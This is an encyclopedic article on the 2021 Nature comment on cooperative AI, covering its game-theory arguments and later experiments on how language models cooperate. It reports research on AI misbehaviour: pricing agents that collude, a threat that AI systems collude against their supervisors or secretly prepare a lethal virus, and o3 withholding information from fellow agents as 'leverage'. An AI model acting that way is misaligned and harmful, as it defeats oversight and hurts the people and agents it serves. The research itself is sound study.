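# The 2021 Nature comment "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground"

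## What the comment argued and where it came from

"Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground" is a four-page comment article that six researchers published in the journal *Nature* in May 2021. They argued that artificial intelligence research should put cooperation at its centre, whether between machines, between machines and people, or among people helped by machines. They used the term "cooperative AI" for research that tries to help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a new charity to support this research.

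The six came from different fields. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who had studied conflict between great powers, ran the Centre for the Governance of AI at the University of Oxford. Yoram Bachrach and Thore Graepel were researchers at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. Kate Larson worked at DeepMind and was a professor of computer science at the University of Waterloo in Canada. Gillian Hadfield taught law and strategic management at the University of Toronto, and Eric Horvitz worked at Microsoft.

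The comment followed a much longer companion paper, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which mapped out the field in detail and whose first draft dates from August 2019. In June 2020 a statement of aims began to circulate among possible co-organisers of a workshop, which took place online on 12 December that year at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. *Workshop: Cooperative AI* (Graepel, Amodei and colleagues, 2020) lists nine organisers, including all six people who later wrote the comment, the computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Sarit Kraus, and Dario Amodei, later the head of Anthropic. Graepel and Dafoe gave the opening talk under the companion paper's title, and the paper's current draft is dated three days later. Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel co-wrote both the paper and the comment. Hadfield and Horvitz, the comment's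 other two authors, appear in the paper's acknowledgements.

The workshop already had the mix of subjects that the comment would call for. Its programme, which the Cooperative AI Foundation (2020) keeps online, includes a keynote by the political scientist James Fearon and papers on the board game Diplomacy, voting rules and machines that serve several people at once.

The following account of the comment's argument is based on published summaries, mainly three. The University of Waterloo, Larson's employer, published *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). Clark (2021) quoted a few of the comment's sentences in *Import AI 248*, an issue of a weekly newsletter on AI research. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, summarised the comment for the Alignment Newsletter and added some opinions. Two of the three summaries come from institutions where the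 comment's authors worked, but the summaries agree where they overlap.

### The case for a separate field

In 2021, AI assistants and recommendation algorithms were already interacting with billions of people every day, with little understanding of them. According to the University of Waterloo summary, the authors expected these interactions to become faster and more complex, with AI systems encountering each other as well as humans on roads, in consumer and financial markets, in mass communication, and in cyber and physical security. Systems that engage poorly with people would fail to deliver the benefits their makers promise and could seriously damage personal and social relationships.

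In the companion paper, Dafoe and colleagues give a small example of poor engagement. Self-driving cars that performed well among other autonomous vehicles had trouble adapting to assertive human drivers, even when those drivers only crept forward at a junction.

The comment argued that cooperative intelligence, meaning the skills needed to bring about joint action that benefits everyone taking part, needed its own field of research. In a sentence that Clark quotes, it called cooperative intelligence "unlikely to emerge as a by-product" of other AI research. The case for a separate field depends heavily on this claim, because there would be little reason to fund and organise the work separately if AI systems picked up social skill as they became more capable. Later experiments have tested the claim. The comment called for direct work on cooperative games and complex social settings, on norms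 and behaviour, and on tools and infrastructure that help people cooperate.

They also wanted AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians, sociologists, anthropologists, political scientists and economists. The companion paper explains that economists have long asked when people reach, or miss, arrangements that would leave them all better off, and that political scientists have asked why costly wars happen at all. Dafoe and colleagues describe cooperative AI as a bet that AI researchers and these other groups would talk productively if they had a common problem and a shared vocabulary. Dafoe and colleagues organise those conversations partly around four capacities: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions.

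In the companion paper, Dafoe and colleagues also argue that, other things equal, earlier is better for this research. Cooperation depends on existing conventions, such as a shared language, a legal precedent or a technical protocol. If companies deploy AI systems across society before anyone has thought about how those systems should deal with one another, they could fix poor conventions in place, and conventions are hard to change once everyone relies on them.

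### Three kinds of cooperation

Shah sorts the comment's programme by who is cooperating with whom, and Clark reports the same three groups.

The standard examples of cooperation between AI systems are games. In the card game Hanabi, all players share one score, but each can see everyone's cards except their own, so success depends on giving and reading hints. In Diplomacy, the players control rival powers on a map of Europe. They need allies to advance, but no rule forces them to keep promises. Machines may also cooperate in ways that people do not. Dafoe and colleagues expect them to communicate faster and more richly, follow the principles of rational choice more closely, and sometimes use a language of their own that humans find hard to interpret.

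Shah's central example of cooperation between an AI system and a human is the assistance game, a mathematical model in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to infer the goal from what the person does, and has reason to hold back while it is unsure. When several people are involved, the machine also needs some understanding of norms and institutions, because it can no longer settle every question by working out what one individual wants.

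Machine translation shows how AI can help people cooperate. It removes the language barrier between two people who could gain from dealing with each other, and the system does not need to bargain or make promises itself.

These groups overlap once machines start to act for people. For example, two people who want to arrange a meeting may each leave it to an email assistant, and the assistants then bargain over times. Shah regards the first two groups as almost special cases of the third, reasoning that an AI system that cooperates well on someone's behalf has improved cooperation among people. Shah also feels best about the third group, because it seems to leave the most room for improvement.

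### Common interest, conflict and what AI researchers studied

Hanabi and Diplomacy pose quite different problems because their players' interests agree to different degrees. The companion paper divides situations into three types. Under pure common interest, whatever raises one participant's payoff raises everyone's. Under pure conflict, one side's gain is always the other's loss, as in chess. Mixed motives cover the broad middle, where interests partly agree and partly clash. For example, a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.

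Two players with payoffs u₁ and u₂ are in a situation of pure common interest if, for any two outcomes A and B, u₁ is higher at A than at B exactly when u₂ is too. The situation is pure conflict if u₁ is higher at A than at B exactly when u₂ is lower at A. Any other situation is mixed. Having the same desire is not enough for common interest. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) gives the example of two agents who want the same prize when only one can win it.

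Cooperation is possible in games of pure common interest and in mixed games but not in pure conflict, so it matters how common pure conflict is. Dafoe and colleagues approach the question with a map of the simplest games, in which two players have two moves each and rank the four possible outcomes from best to worst. Each player has 24 possible rankings, which gives 576 combinations. The order in which a player's two moves are listed makes no difference, so dividing by four leaves 144 distinct games. For any ranking by the first player, exactly one of the second player's 24 rankings reverses it and exactly one matches it. Six of the 144 games are therefore pure conflict in the strict sense, six are pure common interest, and 132 are mixed, which means that all but six contain some common interest.

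Pure conflict is even rarer with three players, because two of them can usually gain by combining against the third. But the map covers possible games and doesn't show how often each of the 144 occurs in real life. Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is relatively rare there too.

They had firmer evidence about AI research. Many of its most famous results with more than one player came from games of pure conflict, such as backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and StarCraft. To see whether this pattern held more widely, they used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort papers about multi-agent situations into the three types, then checked which types the papers in each field cited.

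| Field of the citing papers | Share of multi-agent citations going to work on pure conflict |
|---|---|
| Machine learning and reinforcement learning | around 10–15% |
| Other multi-agent research | 4% |
| Economics | 2% |

Reinforcement learning, in the first row, is the training of AI agents by trial and error. The gap between the rows is wide, but the keywords are a "rough proxy", in the paper's words. A paper that mentions chess may be about something else, and a paper on bargaining may use none of the listed words. Machine learning's lean toward pure conflict is also relative, since at least 85% of its multi-agent citations went to something else.

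Researchers had a good reason to favour games of pure conflict. In a two-player game of this kind, a computer can find the best strategy efficiently, and that strategy limits how badly a player who follows it can do. Mixed-motive games rarely have these advantages. By 2020 researchers were also moving away from pure conflict of their own accord, towards Hanabi, the cooking game Overcooked, alliance politics and simulated tax policy.

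All this supports the by-product claim only in part, because it shows what researchers were studying rather than what their work could produce. Dafoe and colleagues themselves report a case that complicates the claim. Work on poker led to a method called counterfactual regret minimisation, which other researchers later used to improve performance in mixed-motive games. So research on pure conflict can produce tools that are useful for cooperation, but it can't give agents practice in cooperating, because an agent that only plays two-player games of pure conflict never meets a situation in which cooperating benefits it.

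### Where cooperation ends and alignment begins

Alignment research, which was better known than the new field of cooperative AI, tries to make an AI system pursue what its principal (the person or organisation it acts for) intends. Dafoe and colleagues feared that "cooperative AI" would become interchangeable with "aligned AI" and other terms of approval. Dafoe's centre, GovAI, repeats the warning in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, its notice about the paper.

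"Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground" described alignment as a "vertical" problem, between a principal above and a machine below, in which the principal's wishes take priority. The central problems of cooperative AI are "horizontal", between several principals whose preferences all count. Alignment researchers try to get the machine's preferences right, while cooperative AI researchers take everyone's preferences as given and ask how they can all do well together, which involves bargaining, trust, credible communication and commitment. Once alignment succeeds, a person and a machine have purely common interests, which makes them an edge case for the new field.

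The line between alignment and cooperation is less clear in practice, even in the companion paper. Its illustration of the many forms of cooperation includes a panel on alignment, and the caption describes the relationship between a person and an AI agent as a cooperation game. Shah's summary of the comment goes further and uses assistance games, which are a way to align a machine with a person, as the main example of cooperation between humans and AI. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes recent alignment work that frames alignment as a problem of coordination between several agents. It also counts cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the original form of the assistance game, among the methods that draw on economics and game theory.

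The distinction between alignment and cooperation matters because the cooperation problem could remain even if alignment succeeded. Suppose two groups each have an AI agent that serves them faithfully. If both agents show restraint, each group gets 3. If one presses its advantage while the other shows restraint, its group gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both press, each group gets 1. Pressing is better for an agent's own group whatever the other agent does, so two perfectly aligned agents get their groups 1 each when 3 each was available. Making the agents more faithful to their groups would not change this. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which a member of the foundation's staff uses to distinguish the two fields in *Cooperative AI three things that confused me as a beginner*.

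Later writers reach similar conclusions with different arguments. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a system can meet its specification perfectly and still take part in collective dynamics that cause harm, without anyone misusing it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) calls the alignment of one agent with one person "arguably insufficient" because people's goals differ and often conflict. It finds precedents in law, such as a trustee's duty to treat several beneficiaries impartially.

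Where the boundary of cooperative AI is drawn also affects how plausible it is that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, as the comment claims. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* predicts that failures between agents with the same objectives will ease as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about others. The same improvements may make conflict and collusion worse. If cooperative AI includes one person working with one well-aligned machine, much of the field's goal probably will be met as a by-product of general progress. The comment's claim is much harder to dismiss when there are several principals with partly opposed interests.

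There is still a case for a loose border between cooperative AI and alignment. Shah expects a system that is better at cooperating with humans in particular to be easier to align with its principal and also better at cooperating with everyone else. If so, the same research serves both fields. Dafoe seems to treat them as separate. When Dafoe appeared on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025, the host, Rob Wiblin, described Dafoe's view as being that cooperative AI might be about as important as aligned AI, which implies that the two are distinct.

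The foundation has since leaned towards the horizontal reading. *2 Mixed Motive Settings*, part of its online course, names mixed motives as a focus of the field. The staff member who wrote about the prisoner's dilemma treats one human with one AI system as a less central special case, and adds that people in the field still haven't agreed on a single definition of it.

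## The research agenda and its risks

The field's research agenda focuses on four capacities: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments, and building institutions, which are shared expectations, norms or rules that structure how agents behave. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate these capacities with small games in which two players, Row and Column, choose their moves at the same time. The table gives Row's payoff first and Column's second.

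| Game (first move / second move) | Both choose the first move | Row first, Column second | Row second, Column first | Both choose the second move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided assurance (problem C / problem D) | 1, 1 | −0.1, 0 | 0, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| Stag Hunt (stag / hare) | 1, 1 | −1.2, 0 | 0, −1.2 | 0, 0 |
| Chicken (swerve / straight) | 1, 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (cooperate / defect) | 1, 1 | −0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, −0.5 | 0, 0 |

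### What each capacity repairs

In the one-sided assurance game, two researchers, Row and Column, each choose between problem C and problem D. Row is happy with either problem as long as they work on it together. Column prefers C whatever Row does, and would most like to work on it with Row. If Row knows this, Row chooses C too and each gets 1. Otherwise Row has to guess. If Row thinks Column will choose C with probability q, choosing C gives Row q − 0.1(1 − q) on average and choosing D gives 1 − q, so C is better only if q is above 11/21, or about 52%. If Row wrongly expects that Column will probably choose D, Row ends up working alone on D and gets 0, while Column gets 0.5.

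In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can know the payoffs and still fail to cooperate. They can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If a shared stag is worth 1 to each hunter, a hare 0, and hunting stag alone −1.2, then a hunter who expects the other to join with probability p gets an average of p − 1.2(1 − p), or 2.2p − 1.2, from hunting stag. This is better than hunting hare only if p is above 6/11, about 55%. Two hunters who each think the other is 50% likely to join will therefore both hunt hares, although both know they would do better by hunting stag together.

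A single announcement can fix this. If Row says "stag" and Column believes it, stag is Column's best move, which makes it Row's best move as well. Row also has nothing to gain from lying, because with these payoffs hunting hares yields 0 whatever the other hunter does.

Talking doesn't help in Chicken, where two drivers, Row and Column, head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. Row can announce a plan to drive straight, but Row would say the same when planning to swerve, because a driver who swerves gets 1 if the other also swerves and only 0.5 if the other goes straight. Column therefore learns nothing from the announcement and may pretend not to have heard it. If each driver goes straight half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy, and they crash in a quarter of encounters.

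A commitment device can prevent the crash. It makes a promise or threat credible by changing the incentive or ability to break it. If Row throws the steering wheel out of the window where Column can see it, Column's best reply is to swerve, for a payoff of 0.5 rather than 0.

The prisoner's dilemma needs a more complex commitment. Both players already know everything relevant, and each still does better by defecting. An unconditional promise to cooperate fails even if Row is certain to keep it. Column can then get 1 by cooperating or 1.5 by defecting, so Column defects and Row gets −0.5. If Row instead commits to cooperate if and only if Column does, Column gets 1 by cooperating but only 0 by defecting, because Row would defect too.

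Conditional promises are harder to construct, because Row must be able to observe or predict what Column does and tie the promise to it. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, in which American states promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough other states have promised the same. Software could make such promises easier, since one program can in principle read another's code before it acts. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that this idea had not yet found practical applications.

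Most people facing a prisoner's dilemma have no such device, but they often expect to meet again. Suppose Row and Column play the same game repeatedly, and each values the next round at δ times the present one, where δ is between 0 and 1. Both cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever. Keeping to this rule gives a player 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ). Breaking it gives 1.5 now and 0 in every later round. Cooperation therefore holds if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 1.5, or equivalently if δ is at least 1/3. The threat is credible because the best reply to someone who will always defect is to defect as well.

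Under this rule, one mistake ends cooperation permanently. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, so a player who defects by mistake can restore cooperation. With these payoffs, tit-for-tat deters defection at the same threshold of 1/3.

The game must also have no known end. If both players know which round is the last, they will defect in it, so neither has anything to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. Players who can't follow each other's reasoning that far may keep cooperating, so better understanding sometimes makes cooperation harder.

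Dafoe and colleagues use "institution" in a broad sense, and repetition with a shared rule is about the simplest example. Other institutions link separate games, as trade talks at the World Trade Organization do, or change the payoffs with fines and rewards. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by James Fearon, a keynote speaker at the 2020 workshop, that designing institutions is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

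The comment's example of a self-driving car illustrates all four capacities. The car needs understanding to judge whether a pedestrian who is walking fast and looking at a phone has noticed it. It needs communication to read a police officer's wave, or to tell other drivers that it has stopped in a narrow car park because a car ahead is about to leave. When it needs to cross several busy lanes, another driver may make room only if the car can commit to moving on rather than staying in that driver's lane. And all drivers might gain from congestion charges or a navigation app that coordinates their routes, which no car can set up alone.

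Even drivers with the same goal need compatible conventions. In an experiment reported in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, two language models trained on American and Indian rules for giving way to emergency vehicles failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

### How the same skills do harm

So far, the game has affected only Row and Column, but Dafoe and colleagues raise the objection that cooperation can harm people outside the group. For example, if Row and Column are two shops, cooperation could mean keeping prices high and defection undercutting the other shop. The derivation still holds, including the threshold of 1/3, but it now gives the conditions under which a cartel survives at its customers' expense.

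*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) applies this logic to pricing agents built on language models. When one agent gives future payoffs less weight than the other does, it has a stronger incentive to undercut, and high prices are harder to sustain. With the payoffs above, a shop that weighted the next round at 0.2 would undercut its partner no matter how patient the partner was.

Pricing software can collude without anyone intending it. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes earlier work in which simple algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level. There is also real-market evidence from German petrol stations, where adaptive pricing algorithms spread from 2017. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites research which found that adopting them raised margins by 28% in markets with two competitors. This strongly suggests collusion,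 though the evidence comes from prices rather than from any record of what the algorithms had learned.

Dafoe and colleagues list other kinds of harmful cooperation, such as criminals relying on reputation systems on the dark web, bidders rigging an auction, and students sharing answers in an exam. *Back-fire Risks*, a page of the Cooperative AI Foundation's online course, says there is no clear-cut technical distinction between cooperation and collusion.

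AI systems might also collude against the people who supervise them. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), which introduces a variant of Diplomacy designed to reward cooperative skill, leaves open how to build such skill into AI systems without this risk. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) considers copies of one system especially likely to collude, because they would probably share goals.

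Cooperative skills can also help one participant exploit another. An agent that understands its partner well also knows the partner's weaknesses. To communicate when interests conflict, it must learn which messages others accept as honest, and it could use the same knowledge to deceive them. In Chicken, Row can prevent a crash by throwing away the steering wheel, but this is also a threat that secures 1.5 for Row and leaves Column with 0.5. Even the ability to keep a promise can help an extortionist. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, is more effective if victims believe that the attacker will restore the data.

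Researchers can't simply leave out the harmful skills, because cooperation often depends on them. The threat of permanent defection sustained cooperation in the repeated game. Contracts work partly because each side accepts that it will be punished for a breach, and social norms need people willing to punish those who break them. Dafoe and colleagues add that competition between groups has been one of the greatest drivers of cooperative skill. Putting AI agents into rival teams may therefore be a good way to teach them to cooperate, but it would probably also make them better at fighting.

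### Whether more cooperation is good on balance

Dafoe and colleagues reply with the hypothesis that large gains in cooperative skill tend to make people better off on balance if many people share in them. They offer it as a baseline for further research. Rohin Shah similarly wrote in 2021 that achieving the comment's aims would make the world better in expectation, though he linked to some arguments against this view.

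The simplest argument for the hypothesis is that cooperation by definition benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is only a secondary effect. Dafoe and colleagues find it plausible that the direct benefits will usually outweigh this harm when the skill is widespread.

But a secondary effect can be larger than the primary one. When a cartel raises prices above the competitive level, its customers lose more than it gains, because they pay for its extra profit and also lose the purchases they would have made at the lower price. Spreading cooperative skill would help if the customers could organise too, but that is harder for thousands of people who each have a little at stake than for two firms with a lot. AI assistants might make it easier, though *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) warns that some people may have no access to a useful one.

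The argument therefore depends heavily on many people sharing in the gains, which research on cooperative skills can't guarantee by itself. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the argument's strength depends on the social context and call this an important open question.

"Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground" argues that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out, whereas gains in cooperative skill add up. If two chess players both train, neither gains much of an advantage over the other. Partners who cooperate, however, have a reason to help each other improve.

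Coercion usually happens where motives are mixed, so both sides can lose. Chess is a misleading comparison, because the players in a game of pure conflict can't both lose. If only Row can throw away the steering wheel in Chicken, the payoffs are 1.5 and 0.5. If both drivers can do it and both do so at once, they crash and each gets 0, even though their coercive skills are equal. The danger grows if each side hurries to commit before the other, a problem known as a commitment race.

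Coercive skills may also be unequal. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* describes Press and Dyson's discovery that, in the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma, some simple strategies let one player fix a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs. With the payoffs above, Row can make its average payoff over many rounds three times Column's, whatever Column does, by always defecting after Column defects and cooperating 60% of the time after Column cooperates.

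Column's best reply is to cooperate every time. Row then averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 1.2 per round, and Column averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.4. If Column adopts the same strategy, both end up with 0 instead of returning to 1, because each repays only part of the other's cooperation until none is left. Column could try to discipline Row by refusing to cooperate, but *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* reports that extortion withstands this when the more competitive player earns a bonus.

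Dafoe and colleagues say that their argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive skills, they rely on deterrence, and point out that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction because leaders who have them are much less aggressive towards each other. This is a serious point, but the evidence is disputed. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) cite research finding that nuclear-armed states are less likely to go to war, and later work that casts doubt on such results.

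Deterrence can also leave a shared danger in place. Schwartz and Horowitz recall the economist Thomas Schelling's image of two mountain climbers tied together. One can make the other give in by moving closer to the edge, because a fall would kill them both. The tactic may work many times without an accident, but that doesn't show that the risk was small.

Automation could make such threats more credible, because a machine would carry them out regardless of the consequences. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Dead Hand, which would pass launch authority to a lower-level officer in a bunker if its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership. Schwartz and Horowitz asked British members of parliament and two samples of the British public to imagine a Russian invasion of Estonia, and varied the threats Russia made to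 keep NATO countries from helping Estonia. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones. There was also some inconsistent evidence that automated threats were more credible or effective than other explicit threats.

Answers to an imaginary crisis are weak evidence about a real one, but they suggest that a nuclear power could gain from making its threats harder to withdraw. Its rivals would have the same incentive, and if they all acted on it, everyone would face a higher risk of accidental war.

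Deterrence fails against an attacker who has no reason to fear retaliation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* gives the example of an AI system that prepares in secret and then releases a lethal, highly contagious virus. Friendly AI systems might not be able to protect people from it, because attack may be much easier than defence.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers another imbalance, in which AI gives the United States a decisive advantage over its adversaries. To reassure them, the United States would need to commit credibly not to "trample" them, either by sending signals too hard to fake or by making it difficult or impossible for itself to attack. This supports part of the hypothesis, since the ability to commit could protect the weaker side when the two sides' coercive power doesn't cancel out. But the stronger side would have to choose to make that commitment.

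The remaining argument for the hypothesis is that, historically, larger cooperative structures seem to have outdone smaller parasitic or rivalrous ones. Single cells gave rise to many-celled organisms, and tribes to cities and then to ever larger states. This is good evidence that cooperation makes groups effective, but much weaker evidence that it makes their members or neighbours better off. A large state may have grown by conquering its neighbours, and the cells in a body lost their independence. Dafoe and colleagues think competition between groups plausibly drove all these transitions, so the same history supports their worry that cooperation and rivalry develop together.

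The case for the hypothesis is stronger for some skills than for cooperative competence as a whole, and Dafoe and colleagues suggest looking for skills that favour cooperation over coercion. One candidate is cheap talk, messages that bind nobody and don't directly affect payoffs, because an agent can ignore them if listening would leave it worse off. Another is the contract that takes effect only when every party agrees. Row can't use such a contract to threaten Column in Chicken, since Column would refuse to sign. But the contract doesn't protect outsiders from harmful agreements, such as one among the members of a cartel.

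Reputation systems are another candidate, since an agent could use one to become known for carrying out threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* suggests that this will often be less practical, because the agent would have to bear any losses from its threats and escape punishment for them.

The Cooperative AI Foundation still asks for research on which capabilities help or harm cooperation overall, and on what happens when agents' capabilities are unequal. Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University, is using a 2025–2026 grant from the foundation to develop ways to measure the coercive capabilities of AI systems.

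## What later experiments show about AI cooperation

The comment recommended teaching AI systems to cooperate with one another through multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which several agents train together in a shared environment. In 2021 Rohin Shah found this plausible but not obvious, and suggested that pretraining a large language model and then using human judgments to fine-tune it to cooperate might work better.

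Researchers have largely followed Shah on the starting point. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how the field first studied agents that learned to cooperate from scratch, then turned to language models as these became better at interacting with people in ordinary language.

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play four repeated games for up to 500 rounds. They found that showing the agents more of the past reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. They then fine-tuned a small model, Mistral-7B, on written reasoning about long-term gains in one of the games. With the longest memory, fine-tuning raised its cooperation by 15 to 79 percentage points in all four games, including the three not in the training text.

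This is encouraging for Shah's approach, but 98% of the selected reasoning ended in a cooperative move, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless of the situation. Liu and colleagues also chose the text for its style of reasoning rather than asking people to judge it, and they did not train any agents with multi-agent reinforcement learning for comparison. It is still unclear which method works better.

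### When helping costs nothing

Most experiments since 2021 have tested how finished language models play games. Developers built these models for general use, so the experiments are a fairly direct test of the comment's claim that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product.

A model may fail to cooperate simply because it gains by defecting. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes an experiment that removes this incentive. Ten copies of one model work as agents for a fictional company for twenty rounds. The agents hold 100 pieces of information between them, and each agent always has two tasks, which need four pieces each. Agents can look up who holds a piece, ask for it, send what others ask for, and submit finished tasks. A sender keeps its own copy, so it loses nothing by helping. It also gains nothing, because an agent earns revenue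 only from the tasks it submits. But every agent is instructed to cooperate and to maximise the revenue of the whole system.

The best policy is for agents to ask for everything they need, send whatever others request and submit each task as soon as they can. Each task then takes two rounds, one to request information and one to submit, so ten agents working on two tasks at a time can finish 200 tasks in twenty rounds. A simple program that followed this policy averaged 204 because agents needed to ask for less as information spread.

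Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness from inability. In one version, software answered every request truthfully, so an agent only had to ask and submit, and a low score suggests inability. In another, software sent all the requests, and the agent had to answer them and submit its own tasks. A low score in that version suggests unwillingness. The table shows each model's output as a share of the 204 tasks.

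| Model | Nothing automated | Software answers requests | Software sends requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 89% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 80% | 91% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 92% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 75% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 95% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 26% | 86% |
| o3 | 17% | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 14% | 30% |

OpenAI's o3 did worse than the weaker o3-mini. It could do the job when help arrived automatically, but scored only 15% when the other agents depended on its help. The agents also wrote private notes each round, and 39% of o3's notes mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage. One called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market. None of the notes by Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 used such language.

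The models don't divide as cleanly into unwilling and unable as the table suggests. When software sent the requests, o3 submitted only 43% of the tasks for which it already had all the information, so its shortfall can't be entirely due to refusing to help. o3-mini's score fell from 50% to 17% when software sent the requests, even though with nothing automated it answered 95% of requests and almost never mentioned withholding in its notes. Perhaps it couldn't cope with so many requests at once. GPT-5-mini is a better example of withholding, because with nothing automated it submitted 95% of the tasks it could complete but answered only 45% of requests.

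Simple remedies helped a lot. A bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared raised o3's output from 34 tasks to 100, while spelling out the best policy raised it to 63. For GPT-5-mini, spelling out the policy doubled output to 157 tasks, while the bonus raised it to 137. Some of GPT-5-mini's apparent unwillingness may therefore have been uncertainty about what "cooperate" required. Hiding the other agents' revenue, public messages and an agent's own earlier notes helped most models but cut Claude Sonnet 4's output by 15%.

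Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability does not predict cooperation. They found a correlation of 0.16 between capability, as measured by a public ranking of chatbots, and output. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible. Google's models also show the reverse of OpenAI's pattern, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better than the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

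The result for o3 is still a problem for the view that cooperation comes with capability. All ten agents had the same stated goal, and capability should produce cooperation most easily when agents share a goal.

### Differences between developers and generations

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten of the games measured cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and three games about paying into a common fund. The prompts explained the payoffs in words and labeled the moves with neutral letters, so that a word like "defect" could not sway a model's choice.

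Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in prisoner's dilemmas played only once. The models differed much less in coordination, where they scored between 0.62 and 0.85, and in competitiveness, where they scored between 0.28 and 0.38. If general ability produced cooperation, models with such similar skills should cooperate at similar rates. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did, which suggests that training choices matter, although Affonso could not examine the companies' training to confirm this.

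Cooperation rates also changed between model generations, in opposite directions at different companies. The rate fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 6% in GPT-5 Mini, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8% in version 2.0 to 57% in version 3. It also fell after a small update, from 56% in Gemini 3 Pro to 36% in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

However, larger models often cooperated more than smaller ones of the same generation. GPT-4.1 scored 54%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38% and GPT-4.1 Nano 15%. Anthropic's four larger models scored between 69% and 72%, while the cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 40%.

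Some of these comparisons are unfair because the nine frontier models played only against scripted opponents, while the other sixteen also played one another. Claude Opus 4.6's partners had cooperated in the previous round 72% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5's only 50%. After a partner cooperated, Opus did so 93% of the time and Haiku 69%, and both rarely cooperated after a defection. If they had responded the same way to partners who cooperated 72% of the time, Opus would have cooperated about 68% of the time and Haiku about 51%, shrinking the gap from 32 points to 17. This adjustment is probably too large, since some of Opus's partners cooperated because Opus did. The Mini and Nano models faced the same kinds of opponents, and the larger model cooperated more in both the GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 generations.

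Behaviour in the last round varied just as widely. People usually cooperate only 10–20% of the time in a round they know to be the last. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in more than half of last rounds, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from 54% in the ninth round to zero in the tenth and last. The Opus models often mentioned fairness in their reasoning, but Affonso could not rule out that they had also failed to work backwards from the end of the game.

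Gemini's results differed in another set-up. de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* that three reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, cooperated 62% of the time with partners who had a good reputation and 42% with those with a bad one. In the last round with generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected, while Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation.

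Rates for a single model family can differ even more between studies. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Claude cooperated 100% of the time in a group game without communication, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), a Qwen model cooperated in every round. The two studies may have used different versions of Qwen, and their games differed. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports high cooperation in the Stag Hunt and the most trouble with common funds. A cooperation rate describes how a model behaves in a particular game under a particular prompt, not a fixed trait.

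### Understanding the game and adapting to it

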